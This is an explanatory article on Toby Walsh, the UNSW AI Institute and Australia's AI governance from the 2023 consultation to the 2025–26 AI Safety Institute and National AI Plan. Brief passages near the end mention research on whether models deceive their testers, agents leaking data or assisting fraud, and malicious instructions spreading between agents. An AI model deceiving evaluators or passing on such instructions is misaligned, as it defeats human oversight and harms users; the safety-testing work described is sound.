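# Toby Walsh and the UNSW AI Institute in Australia's Consultations on Safe and Responsible AI

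## The 2023 consultation and what UNSW told the government

On 1 June 2023 the Australian government asked the public how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran the consultation on a discussion paper called "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". In 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which would be legal duties for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. It dropped them in December 2025 and proposed a regulator in November 2026. Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, including the computer scientist Toby Walsh, took part in the consultations from the beginning.

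Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW and chief scientist of the UNSW AI Institute, had advised governments before. In 2019 he co-chaired the expert working group behind a report on the ethical development of AI for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, as The New Daily reported in *Artificial Intelligence has mind-boggling potential, but the global risks are profound* (2019). In 2023 he was an external reviewer of a report for the National Science and Technology Council on generative AI, which produces text and images.

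The institute launched in September 2022, according to the CSIRO Alumni notice *UNSW AI Institute launch* (2022), less than a year before the consultation opened. Its interim director, Haris Aziz, said it aimed to link researchers across faculties, join public dialogue on AI and commercialise research, and the university's vice-chancellor expected it to encourage debate on "appropriate regulation", as Inside State Government reported in *UNSW launches AI Institute*. Michael Thielscher later became director, and Brookes reported in *Gig Guide* that the robotics specialist Sue Keay had succeeded him. UNSW says the institute supports more than 300 academics and over 50 research groups, while the more recent entry in the National AI Centre's directory, *UNSW AI Institute*, puts the number of researchers above 350. Because the institute is an umbrella for so many affiliates, a submission from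 one affiliated group does not indicate the institute's position.

### The discussion paper

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, released the discussion paper and the generative AI report on the same day. He had requested the report in February 2023 and received it in March, according to Australia's Chief Scientist (2023). It had to set out the opportunities and risks of large language models over two, five and ten years, and the strategies other advanced economies had adopted since ChatGPT. In the ministerial release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic called safe use of AI "a balancing act" and pointed to the A$41 million for responsible AI in the latest budget.

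*Mind the Gap*, by the law firm Cornwalls, quoted the discussion paper's narrower purpose at the time, which was to find gaps in existing governance and possible ways to fill them. The Department put 20 questions to the public, with answers due by 26 July, but kept the consultation open until 4 August. It asked whether respondents accepted its definition of AI, which risks existing law missed, and whether government and business should face different rules. It also asked about transparency, the measures other countries were taking, and uses of AI that Australia should ban. The Department sketched a risk-based approach, in which more dangerous uses carry greater legal duties, and asked whether it should be voluntary or compulsory and whether it should bind developers, deployers or both. At this stage, "high-risk" meant impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and the two examples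 were surgical robots and the real-time decisions of self-driving cars.

The questions reflected a choice between two approaches. Australia already had laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and online safety that applied to AI, and separate rules for sectors such as medical devices and finance. The government could strengthen these and keep the law technology-neutral, meaning that it applies to a harm whatever technology causes it. Or it could follow the European Union, which was then finishing its AI Act, and write a law specifically for AI. Such a law usually imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as testing a system before release.

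The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, according to its *Published responses*; some respondents had written privately. About a fifth of submissions came from individuals. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) records broad agreement that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Respondents agreed much less on what should replace them. Industry groups leaned towards amending existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI act. Amending existing laws would also be a large task, since respondents together identified at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying.

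### Walsh's article of June 2023

Walsh gave his own first reaction publicly in *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?*, an article for The Conversation that UNSW's business school republished. He began with social media, saying the world had noticed its harms, including misinformation and polarisation, only after they had begun to damage society. He thought governments were "earlier to the party" with generative AI and could still act in time.

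He then described the foreign approaches to regulation in the discussion paper. The United States was regulating lightly, through voluntary codes and standards. Britain wanted to give its existing sector regulators more power. The EU's act would forbid some applications, such as social scoring and real-time biometric identification by police in public places, and allow other risky ones only after safety audits. Walsh called the forbidden uses "high-risk", but the act classes them as "unacceptable" risk and allows high-risk systems under conditions. China proposed security reviews before release, identity checks on users and a requirement that AI-generated content reflect socialist values. Walsh doubted that Australians would accept such strict state control.

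He gave Europe the most weight of the four because of the influence of its General Data Protection Regulation. He counted 17 countries outside Europe that had since passed similar privacy laws, and he expected the AI Act to set a precedent in the same way. Walsh described the government's choice as stronger existing rules, AI-specific regulation "or perhaps some mixture", and did not say which he preferred.

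Walsh was more definite about government procurement. Government is a large potential user of AI, and he argued that the rules it sets for its own purchases can become de facto rules for other industries. As in other markets, a supplier that has to meet a standard to win public contracts has good reason to build the same standard into what it sells to everybody else. Government can set these purchasing rules without a new act of parliament.

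Walsh was more worried about investment than regulation. "The biggest risk, in my view, is that Australia misses this opportunity," he wrote. Britain had just paired its regulatory plans with an extra £1 billion of investment in AI, and he saw no similar ambition from the Australian government. He argued that the internet, GPS and wifi came from public spending on fundamental research and on training scientists and engineers, not from venture capital. He ended by urging readers to make their own submissions.

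Walsh returned to funding in October, after the consultation had closed. Riley reported in *Toby Walsh calls for investment push on sovereign AI* that, by Walsh's figures, the federal government had committed A$124.1 million over six years, while British spending was about 20 times as large in a country three times the size. Relative to size, Britain was spending roughly seven times as much. Walsh proposed spending A$300 million to train 2,000 people to doctoral level in AI, or A$150,000 each. One estimate at the time put the number of such graduates worldwide at about 10,000. He also suggested public investment in computing power.

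Walsh's case for research spending was partly about governance. He objected to a national plan to adopt other countries' technology quickly because "adopters don't get to choose what the technology does". On that view, research spending gives a country some control over AI as well as income from it, and a country that only regulates imported systems has fewer ways to shape them. Riley's article also presents regulation as critical to a domestic industry. So Walsh was asking for both funding and regulation, but in 2023 he was much more specific about the funding.

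### The institute's submission

The institute prepared its own submission, but no copy has turned up, and it is unclear whether it was among the 448 that the Department published. The only information about its contents comes from a different group at the university, the UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a partnership between the law firm Allens and UNSW's law faculty. The Hub wrote to the Department jointly with the business school's Regulatory Laboratory, a research group whose members disclosed that its outside funding came mainly from Google. In the UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), dated 26 July, the two groups declared their affiliation with the institute and encouraged the Department to read the institute's submission too.

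By their account, the institute concentrated on "some of the more technical issues" and found problems with the discussion paper's definition of AI, though they did not say which. They singled out three of the institute's other points for support: agencies and regulators needed their own expertise; legal and regulatory responses needed special consideration where safety or important values were at stake; and education mattered, above all in thinking critically about what AI can and cannot do.

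The second of these comes closest to a position on regulation, but it is compatible with either a dedicated act for high-risk uses or stricter product or medical law, since both would give safety special consideration. The Hub's letter also described the institute as still "preparing" its submission, so these points may come from a draft. The Hub did not say who was writing the submission, and Walsh's role as chief scientist at the time is not enough to show that he was.

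### The Allens Hub's case against a law for AI

Five researchers signed the Hub's submission, which is available in full, with Lyria Bennett Moses listed first. They presented it as their views as researchers, not an institutional position. They began with the discussion paper's first question, on definitions, and answered that the definition hardly mattered because the government should not regulate "AI" in the first place.

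They argued that a legal definition of a technology is useful only where the boundaries of the technology match those of the problem. Their example of a match was human cloning. Parliament objected to particular laboratory techniques, so it defined and banned those. It did not want to outlaw the existence of human clones, and a law that did so would have applied to every pair of identical twins.

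The researchers applied the same test to AI and found that each harm in the discussion paper could arise without it. People faked photographs long before deepfakes, and they write misinformation unaided. A few lines of ordinary code could tell users to harm themselves. Organisations had already discriminated using conventional statistics or plain stereotypes.

Their strongest example was Robodebt, the federal scheme that raised welfare debts automatically by averaging people's annual income, many of them unlawfully. A royal commission had reported on it only weeks earlier. Its errors affected a huge number of people, and nobody could readily be held to account for them, which is what critics fear from AI. But Robodebt ran on rules that people had explicitly programmed. The Hub read the discussion paper's definition as excluding even expert systems, an older type of AI that applies such rules.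 A statute with that scope could therefore have failed to cover the best-known automated failure in Australian government. The researchers concluded that a framework confined to "AI systems" would be fragile as technology changed and would fail to deal with "problems we are already facing today".

None of this was a plea to leave the law alone. They wanted substantial reform in four areas:

- In consumer law, they wanted to close the gap around "dark patterns", website designs that exploit psychological biases to steer people into purchases or disclosures. A design can be unfairly manipulative without being misleading, and the law then had no general prohibition to catch it.
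- Discrimination law let an organisation defend a biased system as "reasonable" if it was useful overall. It also gave organisations a reason to delete data on sex or race, which makes bias harder to detect. The researchers wanted clear testing duties for any decision that rests on inference from data.
- In administrative law they listed 18 federal acts and regulations with wording that lets officials arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Under the Therapeutic Goods Act, for example, the law treats the program's decision as the departmental secretary's own. They wanted such provisions to require transparency, explanation and proper testing.
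- Privacy law should cover small businesses, apply a "fair and reasonable" test to the use of personal information, and let individuals sue directly.

They took as a model a Swiss position paper that rejected a general "AI law" in favour of selective changes to existing statutes. But they accepted specific rules where the technology itself is the problem, as with mass biometric identification or weapons that make their own decisions to kill. They suggested considering bans on AI as the main decision-maker in the use of lethal force and in formal dispute resolution, where they wanted to keep human judges and juries. They also said people should have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. They were sceptical of self-regulation, citing the delays and the imbalance of information in industry codes on misinformation, and preferred compulsory codes that regulators, industry and others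 would design together.

The Hub and Walsh agreed on procurement. The researchers expected purchasing guidelines to have far more effect than ethical principles with no consequences for breaking them. They also wanted the federal government to commit to being a "model user" of AI, with complaints going to the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

The Hub's position was unusual among academic respondents. It favoured the route that industry groups tended to prefer, but with a list of obligations that many companies would not have welcomed. In practice, reform by this route means many bills, several departments and years of coordination. The researchers partly conceded this weakness when they called for a full audit of Australian law and complained of consultations "cutting across each other". The government's interim response also took up an objection of principle, that AI acts at such speed and scale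 that some harms become irreversible, which may call for a response specific to AI. Robodebt does not fully answer this objection, because it shows that ordinary software can do harm at scale but leaves open whether some AI systems bring dangers that ordinary software lacks.

Walsh had not chosen between the routes in June 2023 but later called for AI-specific law. His position and the Hub's are closer than the labels suggest, since both wanted enforceable duties, but they differ over what should trigger a duty. Harm to chatbot users illustrates the difference. In a statement carried by Medianet (2026), Walsh discussed the suicide of a ChatGPT user and said that what OpenAI already knew about suicidal users should have led to "stronger, not weaker, guardrails". He meant the safeguards a company builds into its product, not the government's ten legal duties. A law of the kind he came to favour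 could require such safeguards of a chatbot because it is a risky AI system. On the Hub's reasoning, the duty would apply to any product that encourages self-harm, however it was programmed. The two rules might require much the same of a chatbot, but they would differ on a simple scripted program that the AI-specific law missed, or a new kind of AI risk that no existing statute described. The UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission to Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI*, made jointly with UNSW's Disability Innovation Institute, again urged legislators to look at problems beyond a "technologically scoped context".

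### Walsh's other submissions and the Kingston AI Group

In January 2024, Walsh said in *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?* that he had "contributed to multiple" submissions, but he did not name any. The institute's submission is one obvious candidate. Another is the 28 July submission from the Australian Academy of Science (2023). Walsh is a fellow of the academy, but its notice lists no contributors.

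The third candidate is the Kingston AI Group, a body of 14 machine-learning professors from eight universities. Anton van den Hengel of the University of Adelaide formed it in 2022 to coordinate Australian leadership in AI and advise the government. According to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), the group responded to the discussion paper in August 2023, arguing that Australia had to invest in research and development to create, understand and control AI. Walsh was making a very similar argument under his own name. The annual report does not list who drafted the response, so his part in it, as in the other two, is likely but undocumented.

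The Kingston group's next publication was an essay in a collection on responsible AI, which the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering published on 23 November (ATSE, 2023). The essay lists 11 people, including Walsh and Keay, whom UNSW's profile, *Dr Sue Keay*, describes as a member of the group. It came out after the consultation had closed and was not a submission to it.

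In *The $1 billion dollar question*, Batstone, Gould, van den Hengel and colleagues asked what Australia should do with A$1 billion for AI research and development. They compared a recent federal commitment of around A$100 million, which also covered quantum technology, with more than A$500 million in Canada in 2021 and about A$565 million in Singapore over five years. Their main proposal was a national network of research centres at the leading AI universities. They also wanted to build local ecosystems of universities, start-ups and industry, with budgets fixed for at least five to ten years to help them attract and keep good people. They also called for shared national datasets, especially for health, as well as research computing and AI education from primary school onwards. To show that research pays, they cited a return to the economy of A$3.30 for every dollar the Australian Research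 Council spends.

They did not divide the billion among these items or estimate what each would achieve, so the essay works better as a case for spending than as a plan. They also had a stake in the outcome, because the universities they named as sites for the new centres included several of their own, UNSW among them. Although the collection was about responsible AI, the group proposed no regulation.

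## The expert group and the proposed mandatory guardrails, 2024

Husic released the government's interim response on 17 January 2024, more than five months after the first consultation closed. Besides the written submissions, officials had heard from 345 people at online town halls and more than 200 at roundtables, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*. The government concluded that existing laws probably did too little to prevent harm from AI. It would consider mandatory guardrails for "legitimate, high-risk settings" and leave low-risk uses largely alone. It had not firmly committed to mandatory guardrails, nor had it decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one.

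In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic announced three immediate steps. The National AI Centre, a federal body that promotes the adoption of AI, would work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard, because businesses found the many existing principles and frameworks hard to navigate. The Department would work with industry on voluntary labels and watermarks, which help people and software recognise AI-generated material. A temporary group of experts would help develop options for mandatory guardrails.

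Only the last of these steps concerned binding rules, and the experts could only advise. Brookes reported in *‘Light on and late’* that Husic declared the era of self-regulation over for risky technologies but would not give a timeline for the new rules. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government interim response on the regulation of AI* called the document "light on detail". The Australian Academy of Science was more satisfied, and titled its 2024 statement *Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step*.

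### Walsh's reply to the interim response

Walsh replied the same day in The Conversation's *Australians are concerned about AI*. He called the three steps "all good ideas" but found the response as a whole "a little light and a little late".

Walsh argued that the federal response was late. Each of its three steps followed work that others already had under way. The EU had begun drafting its AI Act in 2020 and still expected it to take about another year to come into force. New South Wales had had an 11-member committee of AI experts since 2021. International standards bodies had worked on AI for years, and a group of companies including Microsoft and Adobe had already built open tools for labelling digital content.

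Elections made the delay more serious. More than four billion people lived in countries that would vote in 2024, and deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of people, had already appeared in campaigns in Argentina and Slovakia. Walsh doubted that voluntary guidelines could protect elections while technology companies were cutting the staff who worked on the problem. His criticism was fair because companies could ignore a voluntary labelling scheme. Compulsory labels also have limits, since anyone trying to deceive voters can remove a label or use a tool that never adds one.

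Walsh illustrated "light" with AI that discriminates in choosing who gets a job interview and biased facial recognition that wrongly puts more Indigenous people in prison. He wrote that the government had identified such risks but had taken "few concrete steps to avoid them". The government had listed possible duties, including independent testing and public reporting on a system's limits, but had imposed none.

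He again thought the biggest risk was that Australia would miss out, and he again compared its spending with Britain's. This time he compared more than £2 billion (about A$3.8 billion) with less than A$200 million and called the Australian sum "20 times smaller". That is close to the ratio of the totals, roughly 19 to 1, but he had just mentioned Australia's smaller size, so a reader could think he had already adjusted for it. The adjusted ratio is about 6 to 1, similar to that in October 2023.

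Walsh's further claim that the response failed to address the risk of missing out was too strong. The Australian Government pointed to A$75.7 million for AI in the 2023–24 budget, including A$34.5 million for graduate programs, and said it would consider whether an AI investment plan was needed, though it did not announce new money.

### The AI Expert Group

Walsh had criticised the government, but within weeks he was advising it as a member of the AI Expert Group. The group first met on 2 February 2024, 16 days after the interim response. Its terms of reference, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), were to advise the Department on "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails".

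Husic named the twelve members in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). About half worked mainly on law and regulation:

- Jeannie Paterson, Ed Santow, Nicolas Suzor and Kimberlee Weatherall, all professors
- Angus Lang, a barrister who specialises in intellectual property
- Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property

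Walsh was one of the technical members, along with Simon Lucey, who directed the Australian Institute for Machine Learning; Peta Wyeth, who studies how people interact with computers; and Bill Simpson-Young, who ran the Gradient Institute, which works on ethical AI. The group also included Aurélie Jacquet, who chaired the national committee on AI standards, and Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, who represented Australia on the panel for an international report on advanced AI. No member came from a large technology company.

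The minister introduced Walsh as a "widely recognised voice on AI development" with leading roles at UNSW and at Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm. The Gradient Institute's *Govt appoints AI expert group* also gave his title at the UNSW AI Institute. But the minister appointed individuals, and the announcement did not give the institute its own seat.

The group was to run for less than five months, until 30 June 2024 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). It is unclear whether the government extended its term. The Department still wrote about the group in the present tense in September, and Startup Daily later reported that it had "since been wrapped up". The permanent advisory body that was to follow it never began work.

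No report or minutes from the group have turned up, and only one of its conclusions is public. According to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper of September 2024, the members agreed that AI differs from other software in ways that "warrant a specific regulatory response". The differences the Department listed included autonomy, the ability to learn from data, speed and scale, and the difficulty of explaining how a system reaches its outputs.

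This was nearly the opposite of the Allens Hub's argument from Robodebt in 2023. But the group's conclusion does not show whether it preferred a new act or changes to existing sector laws, because parliament can write AI-specific duties into either just as easily.

The Department did not record who in the expert group had argued for what, or whether anybody disagreed. It drew the guardrails from several sources, mainly the EU's AI Act and Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and from feedback by experts and others. Walsh belonged to the group that gave the advice, but no public document connects him to a particular guardrail.

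### How the Department would define high-risk AI

The proposals paper had two categories of high-risk AI. One covered systems whose uses the developer or deployer knows or can foresee. For these, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that an organisation consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's rights, under Australian human rights law and Australia's international obligations
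- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar significance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The organisation would then judge how severe and widespread the harm could be, a step meant to exclude trivial uses. The test was much broader than the discussion paper's, which was based on systemic or lasting impacts. It could cover a biased decision about one person's loan, which the earlier test might have excluded.

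The Department preferred principles to a fixed list of uses, such as the EU's, because a list can include harmless systems and miss new ones. But principles make it less certain which systems the rules cover. Organisations would make the first assessment themselves and could take into account how well their own safeguards reduced the risk. A company might therefore argue that its safeguards exempted its system from the rules that require safeguards. The Department asked respondents whether they wanted a list instead, and whether Australia should ban some uses outright.

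The other category was general-purpose AI, models that people can use or adapt for many purposes, such as the model behind ChatGPT. Nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model, and by the time a danger becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The Department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, as Canada planned to do. The EU imposes lighter duties on all such models and heavier ones on those that pose "systemic risk".

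Read literally, the proposal would treat a small general-purpose model as high-risk even if someone used it only to sort recipes. The Department seems to have seen this problem, since it also asked whether all such models should be covered and how to identify the dangerous ones. One possible criterion was computing power, with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS". The glossary defined FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but thresholds of this size normally refer to the total number of operations used to train a model.

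### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would bind developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. In plain words, these organisations would have to:

1. Publish who is accountable for the system and how the organisation will comply with the rules.
2. Find the risks, reduce them and keep looking for new ones throughout the system's life.
3. Secure the system, and check that its data is lawful, suitable and of known origin.
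4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to probe them for dangerous capabilities.
5. Make sure that people can understand the system, step in and, where necessary, reverse its decisions.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with a machine, and make their "best efforts" to ensure that AI-generated content is detectable.
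7. Give people who suffer harm from the system a way to complain or challenge the outcome.
8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers would explain a system's limits to deployers, and deployers would report serious failures back.
9. Keep records that authorities can inspect. Developers would also have to tell the government when they train very large models with potentially dangerous capabilities.
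10. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the other guardrails, before it goes on the market and periodically after that.

The third guardrail included a duty to disclose data sources, which the largest developers were then unwilling to do. Amazon told an inquiry by the Australian Senate (2024) that "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data". Senators also gave Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google answered that it trained only on publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy.

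The strength of the scheme would depend heavily on the tenth guardrail. The Department left open whether developers could assess themselves or would need an outside body or a regulator, partly because Australia might not have enough qualified assessors. Self-assessment would be cheaper and quicker, but developers would be judging their own tests. The Department also completed the first of the January steps by publishing a voluntary standard consistent with the guardrails, so that businesses could start early.

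### A hiring tool under the guardrails

Walsh had asked in January what would happen if AI discriminated in choosing who got a job interview. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources used nearly the same example, a service that scans CVs and decides whether applicants are suitable. It counted this as high-risk because the service could deny people access to work and discriminate against certain groups. It considered a program that fills in payroll forms from timesheets unlikely to be high-risk.

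If a software company built such a tool to sell to a supermarket chain, it would have to examine its training data for bias before the sale. Amazon, for example, had scrapped a hiring program that favoured men. The company would then test the tool, for instance by comparing its error rates for men and women, and record the results. It would also have to complete the conformity assessment and explain the tool's weaknesses to the supermarket.

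The supermarket would have to name the staff responsible for the tool and train them to question its rankings. It would have to tell applicants that AI was helping to select them and give rejected applicants a way to complain. If the tool began leaving women off its shortlists, the supermarket would have to notice this and report it to the developer. If it retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, it might need a new conformity assessment and could even become a "developer" itself. The Department asked for advice on which changes should have these consequences.

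The guardrails would leave some of the problem to other laws. They set no limit on the acceptable difference between men and women. A rejected applicant could complain to the supermarket under the seventh guardrail, but a claim of unlawful discrimination would still fall under discrimination law. The Allens Hub had pointed out that an employer could defend a biased system under that law as "reasonable". Better records would help the applicant prove what had happened, but the employer could still use that defence. If the supermarket replaced the tool with a simple rule that rejected anybody with a gap in their employment, the guardrails would probably not apply, because the Department defined AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs.

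### Three ways to put the guardrails into law

Under the first option, the government would add the guardrails to existing laws one sector at a time. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and the government could learn as it went. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected this route to be slow and to produce different rules in different sectors. Many existing laws also bind only the organisation that uses a system. In the hiring example, new duties might apply to the supermarket but not to the company that built the tool.

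The second option, a framework law, would put the definitions and guardrails in one place, but they would have no force until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with the powers and penalties they already have. This would make the rules more consistent, though gaps in those powers would remain.

The third option was a single AI Act. It would impose duties directly on developers and deployers across the economy, and an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them. To avoid duplication, the act could exempt areas where the law was already strict enough, such as medical devices. The Department warned that the act could still add complexity and that setting up the regulator would take time and money.

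The Department did not recommend an option, but its analysis leaned towards the third because it found that only an AI Act would offer full coverage and consistent enforcement. This option was also the furthest from the Allens Hub's 2023 advice.

### Responses to the proposals paper

The Department took submissions in September and October 2024. No submission from Walsh or the UNSW AI Institute is on record, and no statement by Walsh from those months about the three options has been found. He may have felt he had already given his advice through the expert group. His later support for AI-specific law is not evidence of what he told the government in 2024.

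Other respondents were divided. The Australian Academy of Science supported an AI Act, while the Menzies Research Centre, a think tank aligned with the Liberal Party, opposed one. Walsh is a fellow of the Academy, but its submission cannot be taken as his own view.

In November, the Senate inquiry that had questioned Amazon and Google sided with the Academy, recommending new economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI, in line with the third option. In *Dissenting report*, two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, accused the government of neglecting the threats from AI. They wanted any framework to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without holding back jobs and productivity.

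## The safety institute and the end of the guardrails plan, 2025

The Senate inquiry of 2024 also heard calls for an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studies their risks and gives advice. It employs its own scientists but cannot fine a company or force it to withdraw a product, as a regulator can. An advisory panel, such as the AI Expert Group, consists of outsiders who meet from time to time to offer opinions, usually without the means to test anything. The three bodies could work together. For example, if a safety institute found that a popular chatbot helped people commit fraud, a panel could recommend a rule against this and a regulator could enforce it. Australians asked for all three, but in 2025 the government chose only the institute.

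### The campaign for a safety institute

Campaigners for a national AI safety institute relied on the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, which Australia signed in May 2024. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* quoted the participants' commitment to "create or expand AI safety institutes". The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, later described Australia's commitment more modestly, as a promise to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia became a founding member of that network before it had an institute of its own.

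Several witnesses raised the matter with the Senate committee. Greg Sadler, who speaks for Australians for AI Safety and runs the charity Good Ancestors, argued that the government would miss its economic goals for AI unless it could convince the public that AI was safe. Soroush Pour warned that the next generation of models could gravely endanger public safety, and said an institute would help create an export industry. Pour headed Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests advanced models, and so had a commercial interest. Lee Hickin of Microsoft also wanted Australia to take part in the international network. More than 40 experts asked for an institute in a joint submission.

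The independent senator David Pocock heard what Britain and Canada were spending on their AI safety institutes and said, "That seems very doable to me." He recommended one for Australia, but neither major party took a position, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), a press release from the campaign.

That release, dated 24 March 2025, introduced an open letter to whoever won the coming election. Good Ancestors coordinated the campaign, according to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. In the letter, the campaigners asked for a safety institute and an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Its supporters included the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord; Paul Salmon, who studies the safety of complex systems at the University of the Sunshine Coast; and Yanni Kyriacos of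 AI Safety Australia & New Zealand. They compared AI to aviation, where people are willing to fly because somebody has checked the aircraft. The campaigners said Australia was by then the only Seoul signatory without an institute.

An act would carry more political risk than an institute, which would give American technology companies much less to object to. In April, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) pointed out that an American industry association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had complained to President Trump about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk AI. After the election Husic lost his ministry, and the campaigners took their letter to his successor, Tim Ayres, and the new assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. The Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences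 and Engineering had also asked for an institute.

Walsh supported the idea, but there is little evidence of what he did for the campaign. Information Age, the magazine of the professional body ACS, reported in November 2025 that Walsh, a member of the ACS committee for AI and ethics, had previously said Australia "desperately" needed an institute. The magazine did not say when or where he said this, and no earlier record of the remark has been found. The March press release does not name him among the letter's supporters, and no document found so far shows whether he signed it. The documented organisers were Sadler and Good Ancestors, and Pocock took up the proposal in parliament.

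### What the government announced

On 25 November 2025, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) announced a body that would evaluate new AI capabilities, share what it learned and advise on where laws might need updating. It would also publish research and work with institutes abroad.

In *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), internal briefings released under freedom-of-information law, officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the institute as a branch of the Department with A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. They planned four teams. One would watch for new risks and existing harm, and another would test advanced systems. A third would advise agencies and regulators on safe practice. The fourth would handle requests from the rest of government and track whether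 the responsible agencies had acted on known risks.

Businesses and the public would mostly hear from the National AI Centre, which would turn the safety institute's findings into guidance. The safety institute would not offer a public advisory service.

The briefings also state that the institute "has no statutory powers" and is not an enforcement body. The ministers' announcement was easy to misread on this point because they said the institute would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected the institute to help ensure that products complied with the law before they went on the market. The institute can help a regulator investigate a company, but it cannot compel the company to hand over a model for testing or to delay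 the model's release.

Walsh replied to the announcement with one word, "Bravo!" Other researchers welcomed it with conditions. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland wanted a leader who focused on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and had credibility in Silicon Valley. He reasoned that the institute would have to attract scarce staff and negotiate with companies for access. Alexander Saeri, of the same university and MIT, wanted the institute to focus on frontier risks and have enough computing power to probe the models. These conditions were demanding for a small branch of a government department, and its ability to negotiate mattered more because it lacked legal powers.

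### Staff, budget and work since the announcement

Kate Conroy, a philosopher who leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, became the institute's first general manager in May 2026. She had earlier helped write a framework for governments' own use of AI, which became the national standard in 2024. ABC News (2026) described her as an AI ethics specialist rather than a conventional technical specialist or a former regulator. Her background differed considerably from the one Noetel had described for the leader, although Charlton later said the team included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Salmon, who had backed the March 2025 letter, was due to join in July to lead research on safety science.

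The government did not adopt Saeri's narrower mission either. It asked the institute to cover "upstream" risks from a model's capabilities and training, and the "downstream" harms people suffer from its use. Conroy told a forum in July that she would work on both. A branch with this remit might study whether a model can deceive its testers and how AI affects welfare recipients or shoppers.

Limited funding makes that breadth harder to sustain. Walsh told ABC News that the challenge was to provide "meaningful support and advice given the level of funding it's got". The institute had A$3.5 million for its first financial year. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, a report for the news agency AAP, put the British institute's budget at A$120 million a year and Canada's at A$50 million over five years. Kimberlee Weatherall, who had served with Walsh on the AI Expert Group, put Singapore's at about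 A$11 million a year in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026).

Australia's budget averages about A$7.5 million a year over four years. Britain spends roughly 16 times as much and Canada about a third more. Per person, Australia and Canada spend nearly the same, while Britain spends six or seven times as much as either. But the funding a testing body needs doesn't depend much on population, since examining a given model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one. Agreements with larger institutes can spare Australia some of that cost. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent MP Kate Chaney proposed spending up to A$100 million a year, which would bring Australia close to the British figure.

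Ayres defended the budget at a Senate hearing in June, saying the institute would "get stronger and better over time". He also pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes sit inside government departments, so Australia's arrangement is not unusual. Pocock asked why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment.

Officials had planned to have in-house testing running by 30 April 2026. In May, the Department said only that the institute would be "operational soon". By July it was operating, and Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum* that it was already testing frontier models with technical partners. He said the safety institute was also working with the Gradient Institute to study what happens when many AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, interact. An error or malicious instruction can pass from agent to agent even though no single organisation controls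 the whole system. With CSIRO and British partners, the safety institute was supporting research on how people can check that highly capable systems do what their users intend. Charlton expected results from the CSIRO project later in the year.

The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute also lists agreements with frontier AI companies and joint tests with other countries, including tests of whether agents leak data or assist fraud. The agreements could provide the access Noetel had worried about, but they depend on the companies' consent.

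### The National AI Plan and the government's reasons

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, a week after announcing the safety institute. Under the plan, it would rely on existing law, changing it where it found a need, rather than pass a standalone AI Act or impose the ten mandatory guardrails. The campaigners who had written to both parties in March got the safety institute but not the AI Act.

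In October, the National AI Centre had already in effect replaced the voluntary standard for businesses, which matched the guardrails, with guidance built on six practices (Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen, 2025, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*).

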